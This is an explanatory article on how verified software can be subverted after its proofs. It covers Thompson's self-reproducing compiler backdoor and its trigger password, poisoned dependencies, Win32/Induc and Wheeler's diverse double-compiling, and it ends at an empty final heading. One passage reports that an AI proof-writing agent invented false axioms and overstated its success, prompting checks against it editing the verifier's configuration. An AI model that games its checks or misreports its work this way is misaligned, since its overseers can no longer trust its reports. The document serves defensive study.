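# How Verified Source Code Can Be Subverted Before It Runs: Compiler Backdoors, Poisoned Dependencies and the xz Attack

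## From a proof about source code to the program that runs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. Researchers have applied it to cryptographic libraries, operating-system kernels and compilers. Such a proof usually concerns source code, the text that programmers write, but a computer runs a file of machine instructions that other programs produce from that text. Anyone who can alter those programs, or the file itself, can change what the computer does without touching the verified source code.

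The worry is older than most verified software. In *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, Cox cites a 1974 US Air Force review of Multics, an early time-sharing operating system. The reviewers thought an attacker might do best to hide a malicious change in the compiled form of a routine and leave the matching source unchanged.

### How source code becomes a program

A compiler translates source code into a lower-level language, often assembly, which is a readable notation for machine instructions. An assembler turns assembly into machine instructions. Most programs also use libraries, which are collections of ready-made routines. A linker joins the program's pieces to the libraries they call and produces a binary, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. The compiler, assembler, linker and their helper programs are called the toolchain.

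Every tool in the toolchain is also a program with its own binary. Many compilers are self-hosting, meaning they are written in the language they compile, so building a new version requires an earlier binary.

Programmers distribute software in packages, archives that hold a program or library and instructions for installing it. A package usually has dependencies, meaning outside code needed to build or run it. One component of Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, depends on 1,581 packages, and Cox counted 3,289 commands in its build.

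Two tools protect files on their way to users. A cryptographic hash is a short value calculated from a file, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same value. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can make for a given file, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. Both protect a file from the moment someone hashes or signs it, but they provide no evidence about what happened to it before then.

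### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Source code counts as verified when a computer has checked a proof that it meets a stated specification. An example helps to show how much, and how little, that involves. Protzenko, Zinzindohoué and colleagues (2017), in *Verified Low-Level Programming Embedded in F*, implemented the cipher ChaCha20 in a restricted part of F*, a programming language in which programmers can state and prove properties next to the code. Their theorem about the core function runs roughly as follows. Suppose that the areas of memory for the output, the key and the nonce (a number for one-time use) all exist when the function starts, and that the requested length, len, matches the output area and does not exceed one block. Write m₀ for the state of memory at the start and m₁ for the state at the end. Then, if the function finishes, it has changed nothing except the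 output area, and

m₁[output] = the first len bytes of Spec.chacha20(m₀[key], m₀[nonce], counter).

Spec.chacha20 is a plain mathematical version of the cipher, which the researchers wrote from the published standard. The memories m₀ and m₁ are also mathematical objects. The theorem is about a model of the source code and holds under assumptions. It includes neither a processor nor a C compiler. The seL4 project, whose operating-system kernel has a proof that extends to the compiled binary, warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

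A model can also differ from the source code it is supposed to represent. Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust programs into F*, where programmers can prove things about them. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) examines how hax handles addition. Computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, so a sum can be too large to fit. When this happens, the testing build of a Rust program stops, while the release build normally continues with a wrong number. The F* model includes only the first behaviour. Symbolic Software constructed an example in which F* accepted every proof, although a careless caller could get wrong results from the release build without any warning.

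This was a demonstration, not a flaw in a shipped library. Two months earlier, Bhargavan (2026) had reported in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified parts of Cryspen's own library. Still, the example needs only a build setting, with no attacker or faulty compiler.

A security claim's trusted computing base is everything that must be correct and honest for the claim to hold. "Trusted" here means only that a fault in the component can break the claim; there may be no good grounds for trusting it. Protzenko and colleagues list the F* proof checker and Z3, the automatic theorem prover that F* calls, as part of theirs. They also list KreMLin, which translates their F* code into C, their own pen-and-paper proof that an idealised version of this translation preserves a program's meaning, and whatever C compiler is used afterwards.

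### One verified component, from proof to user

The same group's code now reaches very many people through Python. Researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University wrote HACL*, a cryptographic library, mostly in F*. Python's developers began adding it to CPython, the standard implementation of the language, with *gh-99108*, which replaced the built-in code for two SHA-2 hash functions.

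The route starts with the specification. An error there leaves the theorem true and the program wrong, and this has happened: Bhargavan reports that in nine years of use the HACL* team twice found bugs in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. A malicious edit to a specification would have the same effect. (A doctored copy of F* is a different danger, since it could announce a theorem that nobody has proved.)

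KaRaMeL (formerly KreMLin) then strips out the proofs and writes C. This is the first step at which the program can stop matching its proof. Someone who altered KaRaMeL could make it write different C from the same F* code, and F* would still accept every proof. The known problems at this stage are ordinary bugs. By Bhargavan's count, 245,000 lines of verified F* yield 135,000 lines of generated code, and KaRaMeL adds 1,800 lines of supporting C. Users have found bugs in the supporting C, for instance in code that handles the order in which different processors store the bytes of a number.

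Python's developers do not repeat these steps. They run an import script, kept next to the code in CPython, that copies the finished C files from a local copy of the HACL* repository. The script specifies the revision that the developers expect, but if the local copy is at a different one, it only prints a warning and continues copying. It also doesn't check the files' contents, so it would copy a file that someone had edited on that machine without committing the edit to the repository.

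Next the script edits the files it has copied by rewriting file paths, switching on a setting for verified 128-bit arithmetic, and inserting a header that gives the functions unique names to avoid clashes. CPython's *Algorithm implementations used by the hashlib module* forbids edits by hand and requires every change to go through the script, which at least leaves a record. The script makes these edits after the proof, to files that F* never reads. They look harmless, but the protection against a bad one is a test suite and a developer who looks over the differences.

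Whoever builds Python then runs an ordinary C compiler and linker on the result, and either tool could insert or drop instructions. The build also links the HACL* routines with Python's own unverified C code, which has to meet the theorem's conditions. CPython's wrapper for HMAC, a method of authenticating messages with a secret key, asserts that a length fits into 32 bits. The theorem does not cover some faults. Memory safety, as Protzenko and colleagues use the term, rules out access beyond the end of an array or to memory that the program has already released. It does not rule out leaks, in which the program never releases some of its memory. In October 2025, CPython updated its copy of HACL* to fix a leak in HMAC.

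The software then has to be delivered to users. Python's release managers publish a release tarball, an archive of the source for a given version. Larson (2024) points out in *Isolating risk in the CPython release process* that operating-system distributions and container images take their Python from these archives, so a change to one archive would spread to all of them. That was a reason to move the building of archives from developers' own machines to GitHub, the code-hosting service. The release managers also sign the files. The current method, described in Python's *Sigstore Information*, ties each signature to an online identity and records it in a public log. To check a download, a user has to fetch a second file and run a verification tool. The check still succeeds if the downloaded file was changed before it was signed.

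Even after all this, the verified code may never run. According to CPython, Python uses HACL* for the common hash functions only when OpenSSL, a separate cryptographic library, does not provide them. If OpenSSL provides SHA-256, a Python program that requests a SHA-256 hash normally gets OpenSSL's version, which the HACL* theorem does not cover. Bhargavan himself says that a proof about the F* code is not an unconditional proof about the executable, and each stage of the Python route supports this.

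### Attacks, bugs and where the change sits

Cox separates attacks, in which someone inserts harmful code on purpose, from vulnerabilities caused by innocent mistakes, and he treats them as different problems with different solutions. A compiler bug produces wrong instructions for some pattern of source code, regardless of who benefits, and testing has a fair chance of finding it. An attacker, however, chooses what to change and when the change takes effect. The Multics reviewers imagined a system call that behaved normally except on one very unlikely input. If that input is a particular 128-bit value, a tester who tries a billion random values every second for a century has about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of hitting it.

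A compiler can remove a program's security protections even if it has no bugs and nobody has tampered with it. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, explains that the classic definition of a correct compiler does not guarantee that security properties survive compilation. The standard example is timing. Cryptographers write code whose running time does not depend on the secret key, because otherwise an eavesdropper could learn something about the key by measuring that time. An optimising compiler may rewrite the code so that it takes different paths for different keys. The compiler still counts as correct under the classic definition because the program's outputs are unchanged.

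It also matters whether the attacker changes the source or only the binary. A change to source leaves text that a reviewer can compare with the previous version. If it is the F* source, someone can rerun the proof, and the proof will fail if the new code no longer meets the specification. With a change to the binary alone, the reviewer reads clean source and the proof goes through again, because both concern a file that the attacker never touched. (The 2024 attack on the compression library xz fell in between, with crucial lines in the release tarball that were absent from the repository.)

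The natural remedy for a changed binary is to replace it with a new one built from source, which works if the toolchain is clean. Cox notes that the change the Multics reviewers had in mind would last only until someone rebuilt the binary. If the suspect binary is a self-hosting compiler, however, rebuilding it ordinarily requires an earlier binary of the same compiler.

### Cheap proofs of source code

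For a long time these gaps concerned few people, because experts had to write proofs by hand and few programs had them, but that is changing fast. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, August 2026) presents CryptoProver, a system in which an AI coding agent writes proofs and a conventional verifier, Verus, checks them. The team tried it on curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography that the messaging app Signal uses. People supplied a fixed set of trusted mathematical facts and the contracts that state what callers may rely on from the library's public functions. The agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, wrote all the intermediate specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours, at a cost of $466.99 in model fees. Verus reported 2,031 successful checks and no errors.

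The library's original developers had reported five months of work by three people on their own proof. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable, since the 11.4 hours began after people had prepared the contracts, the trusted facts and the order of work. The second result, perhaps more telling, was for a Rust implementation of ChaCha20 that nobody had verified before. Using a specification that people had written, the system produced the proofs in 15 minutes for $4.14.

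In an earlier version of the system, the agent reported success on 97.1% of the proof obligations for curve25519-dalek. An audit then found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the agent had made up, ten of them false, and that five more had broken proofs elsewhere in the library. Sun and colleagues responded with automatic checks outside the agent's control. One of them addresses a small version of the toolchain problem by rejecting any round of work in which the agent has edited the verifier's configuration or the surrounding tools.

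All of this work is on Rust source, and Verus does not examine the machine code that the Rust compiler produces. The ChaCha20 proof covers only the portable version of the cipher, so a build that selects one of the faster versions, which use a processor's vector instructions, runs code with no proof. The proofs are in a fork, a separate copy of the library. Sun and colleagues left the executable code in it unchanged, but a user who installs the ordinary package still needs some assurance that the two copies match. Sun and colleagues exclude timing and other side channels from their claim, and they do not claim that the human-written contracts are the right ones.

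Most accidental bugs are plausibly in the source code, so verifying more of it would be a real gain, but it would do little against someone who attacks the build. In Bhargavan's experience, bugs turn up in the unverified wrappers and supporting code while large verified components stay clean, and at these prices it becomes realistic to verify the wrappers too. Cheap proofs will also put the word "verified" on many more libraries, and users will reasonably take it to describe the program on their own machine. Yet a thousand verified Rust libraries can all pass through the same compiler, and a backdoor in that compiler could compromise the compiled programs while every theorem about the source code remained true.

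## Thompson's self-reproducing compiler backdoor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force already planned to protect itself against tampered binaries by rebuilding its software from source. Karger and Schell (2002), who had reviewed Multics for the Air Force, recall in *Thirty Years Later* that the Pentagon's contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to hand over source code so that the Air Force could recompile the system. They had pointed out in the review that recompiling would help an attacker who had also changed the source, and would fail against one who had changed the compiler.

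Most of the privileged core of Multics was written in the programming language PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. 3OHA's *The origins of the trusting trust attack* (2022) reprints the reviewers' description of an attack this made possible. An altered compiler could check whether it was compiling part of the core and, if so, add a trap door, their term for a backdoor, or hidden way past a system's protections. The addition would not appear in the compiler's printed listing. Because the compiler compiled itself, the trap door could pass into each new version.

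The reviewers only described this attack, but they did plant a simpler trap door in the Multics development system at MIT. It was harmless unless someone changed one instruction. Honeywell then delivered it to a computer in the Pentagon. The published review hinted at the trap door, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. According to Karger and Schell, the compiler idea led to a rule in the Orange Book, a later US government security standard, that required developers of systems in its highest class to generate new versions from source with a strictly controlled compiler.

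### The three stages of the lecture

Thompson, who had created Unix with Dennis Ritchie at Bell Labs, went further than the reviewers and built the backdoor. He explained how in October 1983, in his lecture for the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. In the published lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) credits the idea to an Air Force document that he could no longer identify. The reviewers later sent him a copy, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

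He began with a puzzle: write a program that prints its own source code. The program can't simply hold a full copy of itself in quotation marks, because that copy would have to hold another copy, and so on forever. The solution is to store the text once, with a gap in it, and to print it with the stored text filling the gap. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, gives an example in the language Python:

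`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The quoted part is the stored text, and `%r` marks the gap. The last instruction puts a quoted copy of the text into the gap and turns `%%` into `%`, which yields the whole line again. Thompson pointed out that such a program can also carry and reproduce any amount of extra material.

Thompson's second stage shows how a fact can survive only in a binary. C programmers write `\n` for the character that starts a new line, and a compiler has to turn this into a number. The compiler's own source can define the value of `\n` as `\n`, because the binary that compiles this source already contains the number. To add `\v`, for a vertical tab, a programmer first has to write the character's number, 11, because the existing binary doesn't recognize `\v`. Once the programmer has compiled this source and installed the new binary, the source can use `\v` instead of 11.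 The number no longer appears in the source, but each compiler binary includes it in the next one it compiles.

The third stage uses the same process to pass on a backdoor through two additions to the compiler. The first checks for the source of login, the Unix program that asks users for their passwords, and makes the compiled program accept a second password. The second checks for the source of the compiler and inserts both additions. To insert itself, the second addition has to contain its own text, so it uses the technique from the self-printing program.

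The attack then runs as follows, where "altered" means the clean compiler source plus the two additions:

| Step | Compiler binary in use | Source compiled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | Altered compiler source | Infected compiler |
| 2 | Infected, from step 1 | Clean compiler source | Infected compiler |
| 3 | Infected, from step 2 | Clean compiler source | Infected compiler, identical to that from step 2 |
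| 4 | Infected, from step 3 | Clean login source | Login program with a second password |

The attacker needs the altered source only for step 1 and can then delete it. The victims can carry out the other steps themselves, using source they have read line by line.

### How the original code worked

At a conference in March 2023, Thompson said that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Cox then asked for it and published it with a commentary and an emulator, a program that imitates the old machine, so that readers can run the code on the Sixth Edition of Unix. The code is 99 lines of C and a 20-line script.

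Cox had expected something that worked on the compiler's internal representation of a program. What he found was a text substitution. The backdoor sits in the preprocessor, the part of the compiler that reads the source first, and its main function, `codenih`, examines each line as it arrives. ("Nih" stands for "not invented here".) In login, it looks for the line

`namep = crypt(pwbuf);`

which scrambles the password that the user has typed, so that login can compare it with the scrambled password on file. The function adds some code to the end of this line in memory and leaves the file on disk alone. If the user typed "codenih", the added code moves two pointers to the ends of the strings that login is about to compare, and login finds nothing wrong.

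The function detects the compiler by looking for three lines in a fixed order and counting the ones it has found. The first is a distinctive line that sets an option to `"-P"`. The second, `while(getline()) {`, starts the loop that reads the input, and the function adds a call to itself there. Because this line could easily appear in other programs, the function ignores it unless it has already found the first. The third, `fflush(obuf);`, writes out the last of the output. There the function adds a call to a second function, `repronih`, which prints the text of the entire backdoor at the end of the compiler's source. `repronih` stores this text as a list of numbers, which it prints both as numbers, to recreate the list, and as ordinary text.

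`codenih` does nothing when someone asks the compiler to print the preprocessor's output, where a suspicious user could otherwise easily see the extra code.

In Cox's run, the clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the infected one was 12,918, about a fifth larger. The binaries from steps 1 and 2 differed in six bytes, only because the compiler stores the source file's name and he had given the altered file a different name. After another round, the binaries matched exactly. He installed the infected compiler, rebuilt both the compiler and login from clean source, and used the password "codenih" to log in as root, the account with full control of the machine.

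### Conflicting accounts of the Bell Labs trial

Thompson also tried the backdoor on colleagues. Cox, who compared many accounts, is confident that the victims were the PWB group, which developed the Programmer's Workbench version of Unix. 3OHA and CNCF's *“Unix Support Group” event*, an entry in a catalogue of software attacks, name the Unix Support Group instead. The CNCF entry adds that Thompson lured the group with a feature that older compilers lacked and that the backdoor reached login within a month. That entry relies on secondary sources, whereas the case for PWB includes testimony from someone who was there.

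The oldest accounts are two messages from 4 November 1982, which Plotnick (1983) found in an archive and reposted in *Need trojan horse info*. In the first, Ritchie wrote that the backdoor survived for several months on another Bell Labs system, until someone happened to copy over a preprocessor binary from a different machine. In a reply the same day, John Mashey, who had used one of the infected PWB systems, wrote that the PWB group had found the backdoor. Thompson had made the extra code a separate function, so its name appeared in the compiler's list of symbols but nowhere in the source. Mashey doubted that anyone would have understood what had happened if Thompson had not left his files lying around on the research group's computer.

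Thompson remembers it differently. He wrote in *Thompson trojan put into practice* (Thompson, 2021) that PWB recompiled the compiler and saw it grow by one byte, then by another. His own bug had added the extra byte. They played with the compiler until they broke the self-copying part, and he was not sure they ever realised what was going on. At the 2023 conference he said more firmly that they had broken it without finding out what it was. Douglas McIlroy, the former colleague whose message Thompson was answering, took the opposite view and was impressed that PWB had found the backdoor without looking for it. In the same exchange, Linderman (2021) recalled that Larry Wehr had listed the compiler's symbols, possibly because of the extra byte, and come across a routine that the source did not contain.

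Much of this is consistent. PWB noticed that something was wrong with the binary, and at least one person there probably traced it to an unexplained function. Whether that counts as discovery depends on how much they understood, and Mashey's remark about the files suggests that they could not learn enough from the binary alone. Thompson's flat denial is hard to reconcile with the account of Mashey, who was among the recipients and wrote within about eight years of the event. Ritchie's and Thompson's endings also conflict, unless they concern different machines, which they may, since Mashey mentions more than one infected system.

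The famous story that the compiler grew by one byte at each recompilation also can't be quite right. Cox notes that the Sixth Edition rounded binaries up to an even number of bytes, so the compiler would have grown by two bytes at every second recompilation. Thompson didn't keep the faulty version, and the code he released does not grow.

Both clues were in the binary, and a more careful attacker could have avoided them by fixing the bug and hiding the function's name. The accounts agree that the infected compiler never left Bell Labs. Ritchie promised this in 1982, though he admitted to considerable temptation because the National Security Agency was acquiring Unix at about that time.

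### What a proof would have achieved

Suppose that someone had verified the source of login. Leaving out the details, the theorem would state that for every user u and typed password p,

login accepts (u, p) if and only if crypt(p) = stored(u).

The binary from step 4 follows another rule:

login accepts (u, p) if and only if crypt(p) = stored(u) or p = "codenih".

The attacker changed only the binary, so the theorem about the source is still true. Ordinary tests would also pass unless a tester happened to try that one word. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny will protect you from using untrusted ..."

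*Formal Compiler Verification with ACL2* (Würthinger, 2006) uses a small example to show why verifying the compiler as well isn't enough. ACL2 is a theorem prover with its own Lisp-like programming language. The compiler in the example translates a simple version of that language into instructions for an imaginary machine. The main theorem, which builds on more than 100 smaller ones, is that if a source program is well formed and its compiled version produces a result, that result is the one the source program should produce.

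The compiler is also self-hosting, so it can be checked with the bootstrap test, which is common for such compilers. Another compiler first compiles the source into a binary. That binary compiles the same source into a second binary, which compiles it again into a third. The test passes if the second and third are identical. Würthinger then replaces the initial compiler with a malicious one. When its input is the verified compiler's source, it ignores the source and outputs a copy of itself. When the input is a chosen login program, it outputs something harmful, and it compiles everything else correctly. All three binaries are then copies of the malicious compiler, so the test passes, and every theorem about the source still holds.

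A little notation makes clear what is missing. Let S be the verified compiler source, and let bₙ(S) be the output when the compiler binary bₙ compiles S. Each generation produces the next:

bₙ₊₁ = bₙ(S).

The proof about S supports only the claim that if bₙ translates S faithfully, then bₙ₊₁ is a correct compiler. Induction also needs a base case, and the proof does not cover b₀, the binary that came from somewhere else. If b₀ is infected, so is every later binary. Goerigk's *Compiler Verification Revisited* uses Thompson's scenario to prove the general result that verifying a compiler's source does not guarantee a correct compiler.

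The proof still rules out a backdoor in S itself, so a faithful translation of S would be safe to use. Würthinger's remedy is to prove the compiled compiler correct instead of its source. Another remedy is to use a second, independent compiler, as Wheeler's diverse double-compiling does.

### The problem of recognising the compiler

The attack lasts only as long as the infected compiler recognizes when it is compiling its own successor. No program can do this reliably for every possible successor, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike. The backdoor therefore has to look for something specific in the source code, and it can stop reproducing when programmers change that code, as they often do.

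Würthinger's malicious compiler is very fragile. It compares its whole input with a stored copy of the compiler's source, so changing one expression would end the infection. Even if it accepted a changed version, it would output a copy of itself, and programmers would notice that their new features were missing. Thompson's design handles changes much better because it checks only three lines and adds to the new source instead of replacing it. Programmers can rewrite the rest of the file and still get the features they wrote, along with the backdoor.

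The backdoor depends on those three lines staying exactly as they are, and we can work out from the published code what happens if they change. If a programmer tidying up the code adds a space in the middle of the first or second line, the count stops too early, the backdoor inserts nothing, and the next compiler is clean without anyone noticing. If the space is in the third line, the backdoor has already inserted a call to `codenih` but never adds the function itself. The linker then reports that `codenih` is missing, and a programmer who searches the source for that name won't find it.

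In the Fifth Edition of Unix, released in June 1974, the preprocessor handled only files that began with the character `#`, and the compiler's main source file did not begin with one. Cox concludes that the backdoor therefore could not have copied itself on that system. From this and file dates of June 1975, he infers that the code was written in the year between.

This should give a defender some comfort, but not much. An attacker can make the backdoor look for several alternative sets of lines, or choose lines that have stayed the same for years. One who still has access can update the backdoor whenever the compiler changes. Users may also install a new backdoored binary themselves. Mashey recalled, in one of the messages that Plotnick reposted, that PWB's old compiler could seldom compile the newest compiler source, so they always had to fetch a new binary with it. An attacker who supplies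 that binary doesn't need the backdoor in the old one to match the new source. Large changes to a compiler probably do disable a backdoor eventually if nobody updates it, but users can't tell whether this has happened, or whether there ever was a backdoor.

The technique still works. Cox wrote a version for the present-day Go compiler that makes a program print "backdoored!" when it should print "hello, world". The backdoor survives a rebuild from clean source, and it too depends on exact pieces of text in the compiler. Thompson said in his lecture that he could equally have chosen an assembler, a loader or processor microcode, and that such backdoors are harder to detect at lower levels. Moving the attack to another tool can also remove the need to recognise compiler source. A 2026 attack does this by targeting strip, a tool that removes symbols from finished binaries.

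### Win32/Induc

In 2009 a virus similar to Thompson's backdoor appeared on ordinary computers. Win32/Induc infected installations of Delphi, a system for writing Windows programs, and every program that developers then built with an infected installation carried the virus. Skrimstad's University of Oslo thesis treats it as a real-world compiler attack.

Induc infected a standard Delphi library file, SysConst, rather than the compiler itself. When someone ran an infected program on a computer with Delphi, the virus added its code to a copy of the SysConst source and compiled it with Delphi's own compiler. It then replaced the precompiled SysConst that Delphi builds into programs with the infected version. The developers' own source stayed clean, but rebuilding from it on the same computer brought the virus back, much as recompiling login brought back Thompson's backdoor.

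Induc spread through finished programs, so it did not need to survive a recompilation of the compiler. Any Delphi developer who ran an infected program could begin producing infected software. The virus only had to find a Delphi installation and one library file in it, which is far easier than recognising a new version of a compiler. Reinstalling Delphi from a clean copy removed the virus until the next infected program ran. The first version did nothing except spread.

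## Wheeler's diverse double-compiling

An infected compiler passes the bootstrap test because every binary in that test descends from the suspect compiler. In 1998 the programmer Henry Spencer suggested, in a posting of a few sentences, that using a compiler from a different family could avoid this dependence. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) developed the idea into a method he called diverse double-compiling (DDC), stated its assumptions and tried it on real compilers.

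### The procedure

Let A be the compiler binary under test and s_A the source it supposedly came from. The supplier supposedly made A by compiling s_A with a parent compiler P, whose source is s_P. The parent is often just the previous version. Suppliers also like to have a new compiler compile itself, and then s_P and s_A are the same. Finally, let T be a second compiler, and write X(s) for the binary that results when compiler X compiles source s. The tester then takes three steps:

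1. Compile the parent's source with T: stage 1 = T(s_P).
2. Compile the source of A with the result: stage 2 = stage 1(s_A).
3. Compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

A match is evidence that A is a faithful translation of s_A. Neither A nor P runs during these steps, so a backdoor in either cannot copy itself.

Wheeler recommends repeating the supplier's own build before DDC to see whether it produces A again. An infected compiler will pass this check too. But if the check fails, the tester is missing a source file, a setting or the right version of some tool, and DDC would fail for the same reason.

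Stage 2 should equal A even when T and P have nothing in common. DDC doesn't require two compilers to produce the same bytes from the same source, which they almost never do, though Wheeler complains on *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that readers keep thinking it does. If two C compilers each compile a short program that prints the result of 2 + 2, the two binaries will differ, but both will print 4. In DDC, the program that both compilers translate is itself a compiler, so its output is another binary. Stage 1 and P are two translations of s_P. They may differ in size and speed or even run on different processors, but they should produce the same output from the same input. When the input is s_A, P's output is A and stage 1's output is stage 2.

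### A small example

Suppose a compiler compiles itself, so that s_P and s_A are the same source, s. At one point in s, the compiler doubles a number. The source also contains the compiler's rule for translating a doubling, which is to add the number to itself (`ADD r,r`). T's rule is to multiply the number by two (`MUL r,2`). The infected version of A also contains extra instructions, `BAD`, which copy themselves into the output whenever A compiles s. The table shows only the relevant parts of each binary.

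| | Clean A | Infected A |
|---|---|---|
| A, the binary under test | `ADD r,r` | `ADD r,r` + `BAD` |
| A(s), the supplier's build repeated | `ADD r,r` | `ADD r,r` + `BAD` |
| Stage 1 = T(s) | `MUL r,2` | `MUL r,2` |
| Stage 2 = stage 1(s) | `ADD r,r` | `ADD r,r` |
| Stage 2 compared with A | Match | Mismatch |

Stage 1 contains a multiplication because T produced it. But stage 1 is a working copy of the compiler that s describes, so it translates doubling into addition, and stage 2 contains `ADD r,r`. When A is infected, the tester gets both a warning and a clean compiler, and can start looking for the cause where the two files differ.

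If T carries the same backdoor, stage 1 becomes `MUL r,2` + `BAD`, stage 2 becomes `ADD r,r` + `BAD`, and the infected A passes. If T carried a different backdoor that reacts to s, stage 2 would contain different extra bytes and the comparison would fail. An attacker therefore needs both compilers to add exactly the same bytes to stage 2 and A to get past DDC.

### Assumptions and proofs

Wheeler calls T the "trusted" compiler, but it may contain many bugs and backdoors as long as none of them affects the result when it compiles s_P. For example, a compiler that inserts a secret password into every login program could still serve as T. T must support every language feature that s_P uses, including nonstandard ones.

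P must be deterministic when it compiles s_A, always giving the same output for the same input, but T need not be. Some compilers make random choices, but GCC, the GNU project's widely used compiler, lets users fix the starting value of its random number generator. The tester also needs the sources and settings that the supplier used, and a machine that can be trusted to run the steps and compare the files correctly.

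Wheeler wrote these assumptions in first-order logic and used an automatic prover, Prover9, to find three proofs. A separate program, Ivy, checked every step. He used a third tool, Mace4, to confirm that the assumptions behind each proof do not contradict one another, since any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

The central theorem is

if stage 2 = A, then A corresponds exactly to s_A,

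where "corresponds exactly" means that A does what s_A specifies and nothing else. The argument is short. T translates s_P accurately, so stage 1 is the compiler that s_P describes. That compiler translates s_A accurately, so stage 2 corresponds exactly to s_A. If A is identical to stage 2, then A does too. Nothing in this argument depends on where A came from or on whether any compiler is deterministic.

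Determinism matters for another theorem, which shows that an honest compiler will pass. Suppose that P corresponds to s_P, that the supplier made A by compiling s_A with P, and that s_P describes a compiler that produces the same output for s_A on every run and every machine involved. Then A must equal stage 2. The remaining proof shows that P corresponds to s_P if P's own parent compiled s_P accurately. A nondeterministic compiler can cause a false alarm, but it can't make an infected binary pass if the assumptions of the central theorem hold. A mismatch shows that at least one assumption about an honest build is false, but not which one. Even a harmless A would fail if it had a few unused bytes at the end.

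The logic is hard to dispute. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the premise that T compiles s_P accurately, and the proofs provide no evidence for that. Wheeler describes a pass as "not a mathematical proof, but more like a legal one", and a tester can strengthen the evidence by repeating DDC with other compilers.

Still, this premise supplies the base case that was missing from the proof of a compiler's source. If someone has proved s_A correct and A passes DDC, then A is a correct compiler, provided that T compiled one particular program correctly. That is a much smaller assumption than trusting the whole history of A.

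The tester doesn't use T for everything because T may be slow, expensive or short of features. More importantly, if T replaced A, everyone would depend on T alone and an attacker would only have to subvert T, whereas an attacker has to subvert both compilers when T is used to check A.

### Tests on tcc, Lisp and GCC

Wheeler first tried DDC on tcc, a small C compiler by Fabrice Bellard, with GCC as T. He built a tcc binary through a chain of three versions and checked whether DDC would reproduce the last one. The compiler includes a library in an archive format that records the time of compilation, so he compared the library's object file before it was archived.

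The results did not match, and it took Wheeler a lot of work to find the two causes. The first involved x86 instructions that have a short form for small constants. tcc checks whether a constant fits by cutting it down to 8 bits and comparing the result with the original, but it compiled this comparison incorrectly. As a result, a tcc compiled by tcc wrote some instructions in six bytes where a tcc compiled by GCC used three. The second cause was that tcc stored certain ten-byte numbers in twelve bytes without setting the last two, so whatever was in memory at the time ended up in the binary. After Wheeler changed the tcc source slightly to avoid both problems, the compiler and the library matched exactly.

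GCC had also compiled the first tcc in the chain, so this test could not have exposed a backdoor that GCC inserts into tcc. The test does show how sensitive the comparison is. One of the two harmless faults was a compiler bug, which Wheeler later found on tcc's list of known defects.

He then needed a compiler known to be malicious. Goerigk had written a correct Lisp compiler and a corrupted one with a backdoor of Thompson's kind, and Wheeler adapted both to Common Lisp. Each binary could reproduce itself from the clean source and compiled a factorial function correctly. With the Common Lisp system CLISP as T, stage 2 was identical to the correct binary and different from the corrupted one. The differences included code that compared the compiler's input with a login program, a comparison that serves no legitimate purpose in a compiler.

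Wheeler meant the last test to show that DDC works on a large industrial compiler. He first planned to check the GCC binary in Fedora, a Linux distribution. This failed because Fedora had not recorded everything that went into the build, and help from an engineer at Red Hat, Fedora's sponsor, was not enough. He therefore built his own binary of GCC's C compiler, version 3.0.4, and used Intel's compiler, icc, as T. He chose this old version because icc could not easily compile the three newer ones he tried. Fedora's own GCC could not compile version 3.1.1 either.

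Some obstacles were trivial. GCC's build puts the name of the working directory into the binary, so both builds had to use the same name, and one build script used an obsolete form of a standard command. The hard one concerned libiberty, a library of helper routines. The build copied libiberty from one stage to the next, although according to GCC's documentation each stage of a full build recompiled the whole compiler. The finished binary was therefore a mixture of code from two compilers. Once Wheeler changed the build to recompile libiberty as well, every file matched bit for bit.

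This is good evidence that DDC works on a program of GCC's size, but it isn't evidence that the GCC binaries people were using in 2009 were clean, because Wheeler tested one he had built for the purpose. He also left the assembler, linker, standard C library and operating system out of the test.

### Later uses

GNU Mes was the subject of the first public use of diverse double-compiling that Wheeler knows of by anyone other than himself. Mes is a small C compiler and Scheme interpreter that the Guix distribution uses as a starting point for building its other software. Developers compiled it on three distributions (Guix, Nix and Debian) with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got the same Mes binary every time. Wheeler was delighted but thinks the result adds only limited confidence, because most of these checks relied on different versions of the same compiler, C library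 and kernel.

Skrimstad's thesis turned to the compiler for Go. It presents a self-copying attack on that compiler and then, by Wheeler's account, detects it by running DDC with three starting compilers. Each extra compiler is one more that an attacker would have had to infect in the same way. Wheeler also lists a 2023 master's thesis by Niklas Rosencrantz, which applies DDC to a hypothetical theft of bitcoin through a backdoored compiler. (The Camlboot project made a related check on the compiler for OCaml.)

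A programmer who publishes as pommicket found a harmless mismatch when comparing a tcc built through a series of home-made tools with one built using GCC. The two files became identical after the home-made tcc compiled tcc once more. The programmer was not sure why the extra round was necessary. One possible explanation is a small translation error early in the chain, which would disappear once a properly working tcc had compiled its own source.

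A more recent example is Helix, a programming language whose compiler starts from 299 bytes written by hand. Helix's *Nine rungs from 299 bytes to a compiler* reports that in June 2026, two builds, one starting from GCC and the other from those bytes, produced identical copies of an early Helix compiler. The project acknowledges that this result covers one step in the chain and that both builds used the same operating system, hardware and supporting tools. Nobody unconnected with the project had yet repeated it.

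### What a match leaves open

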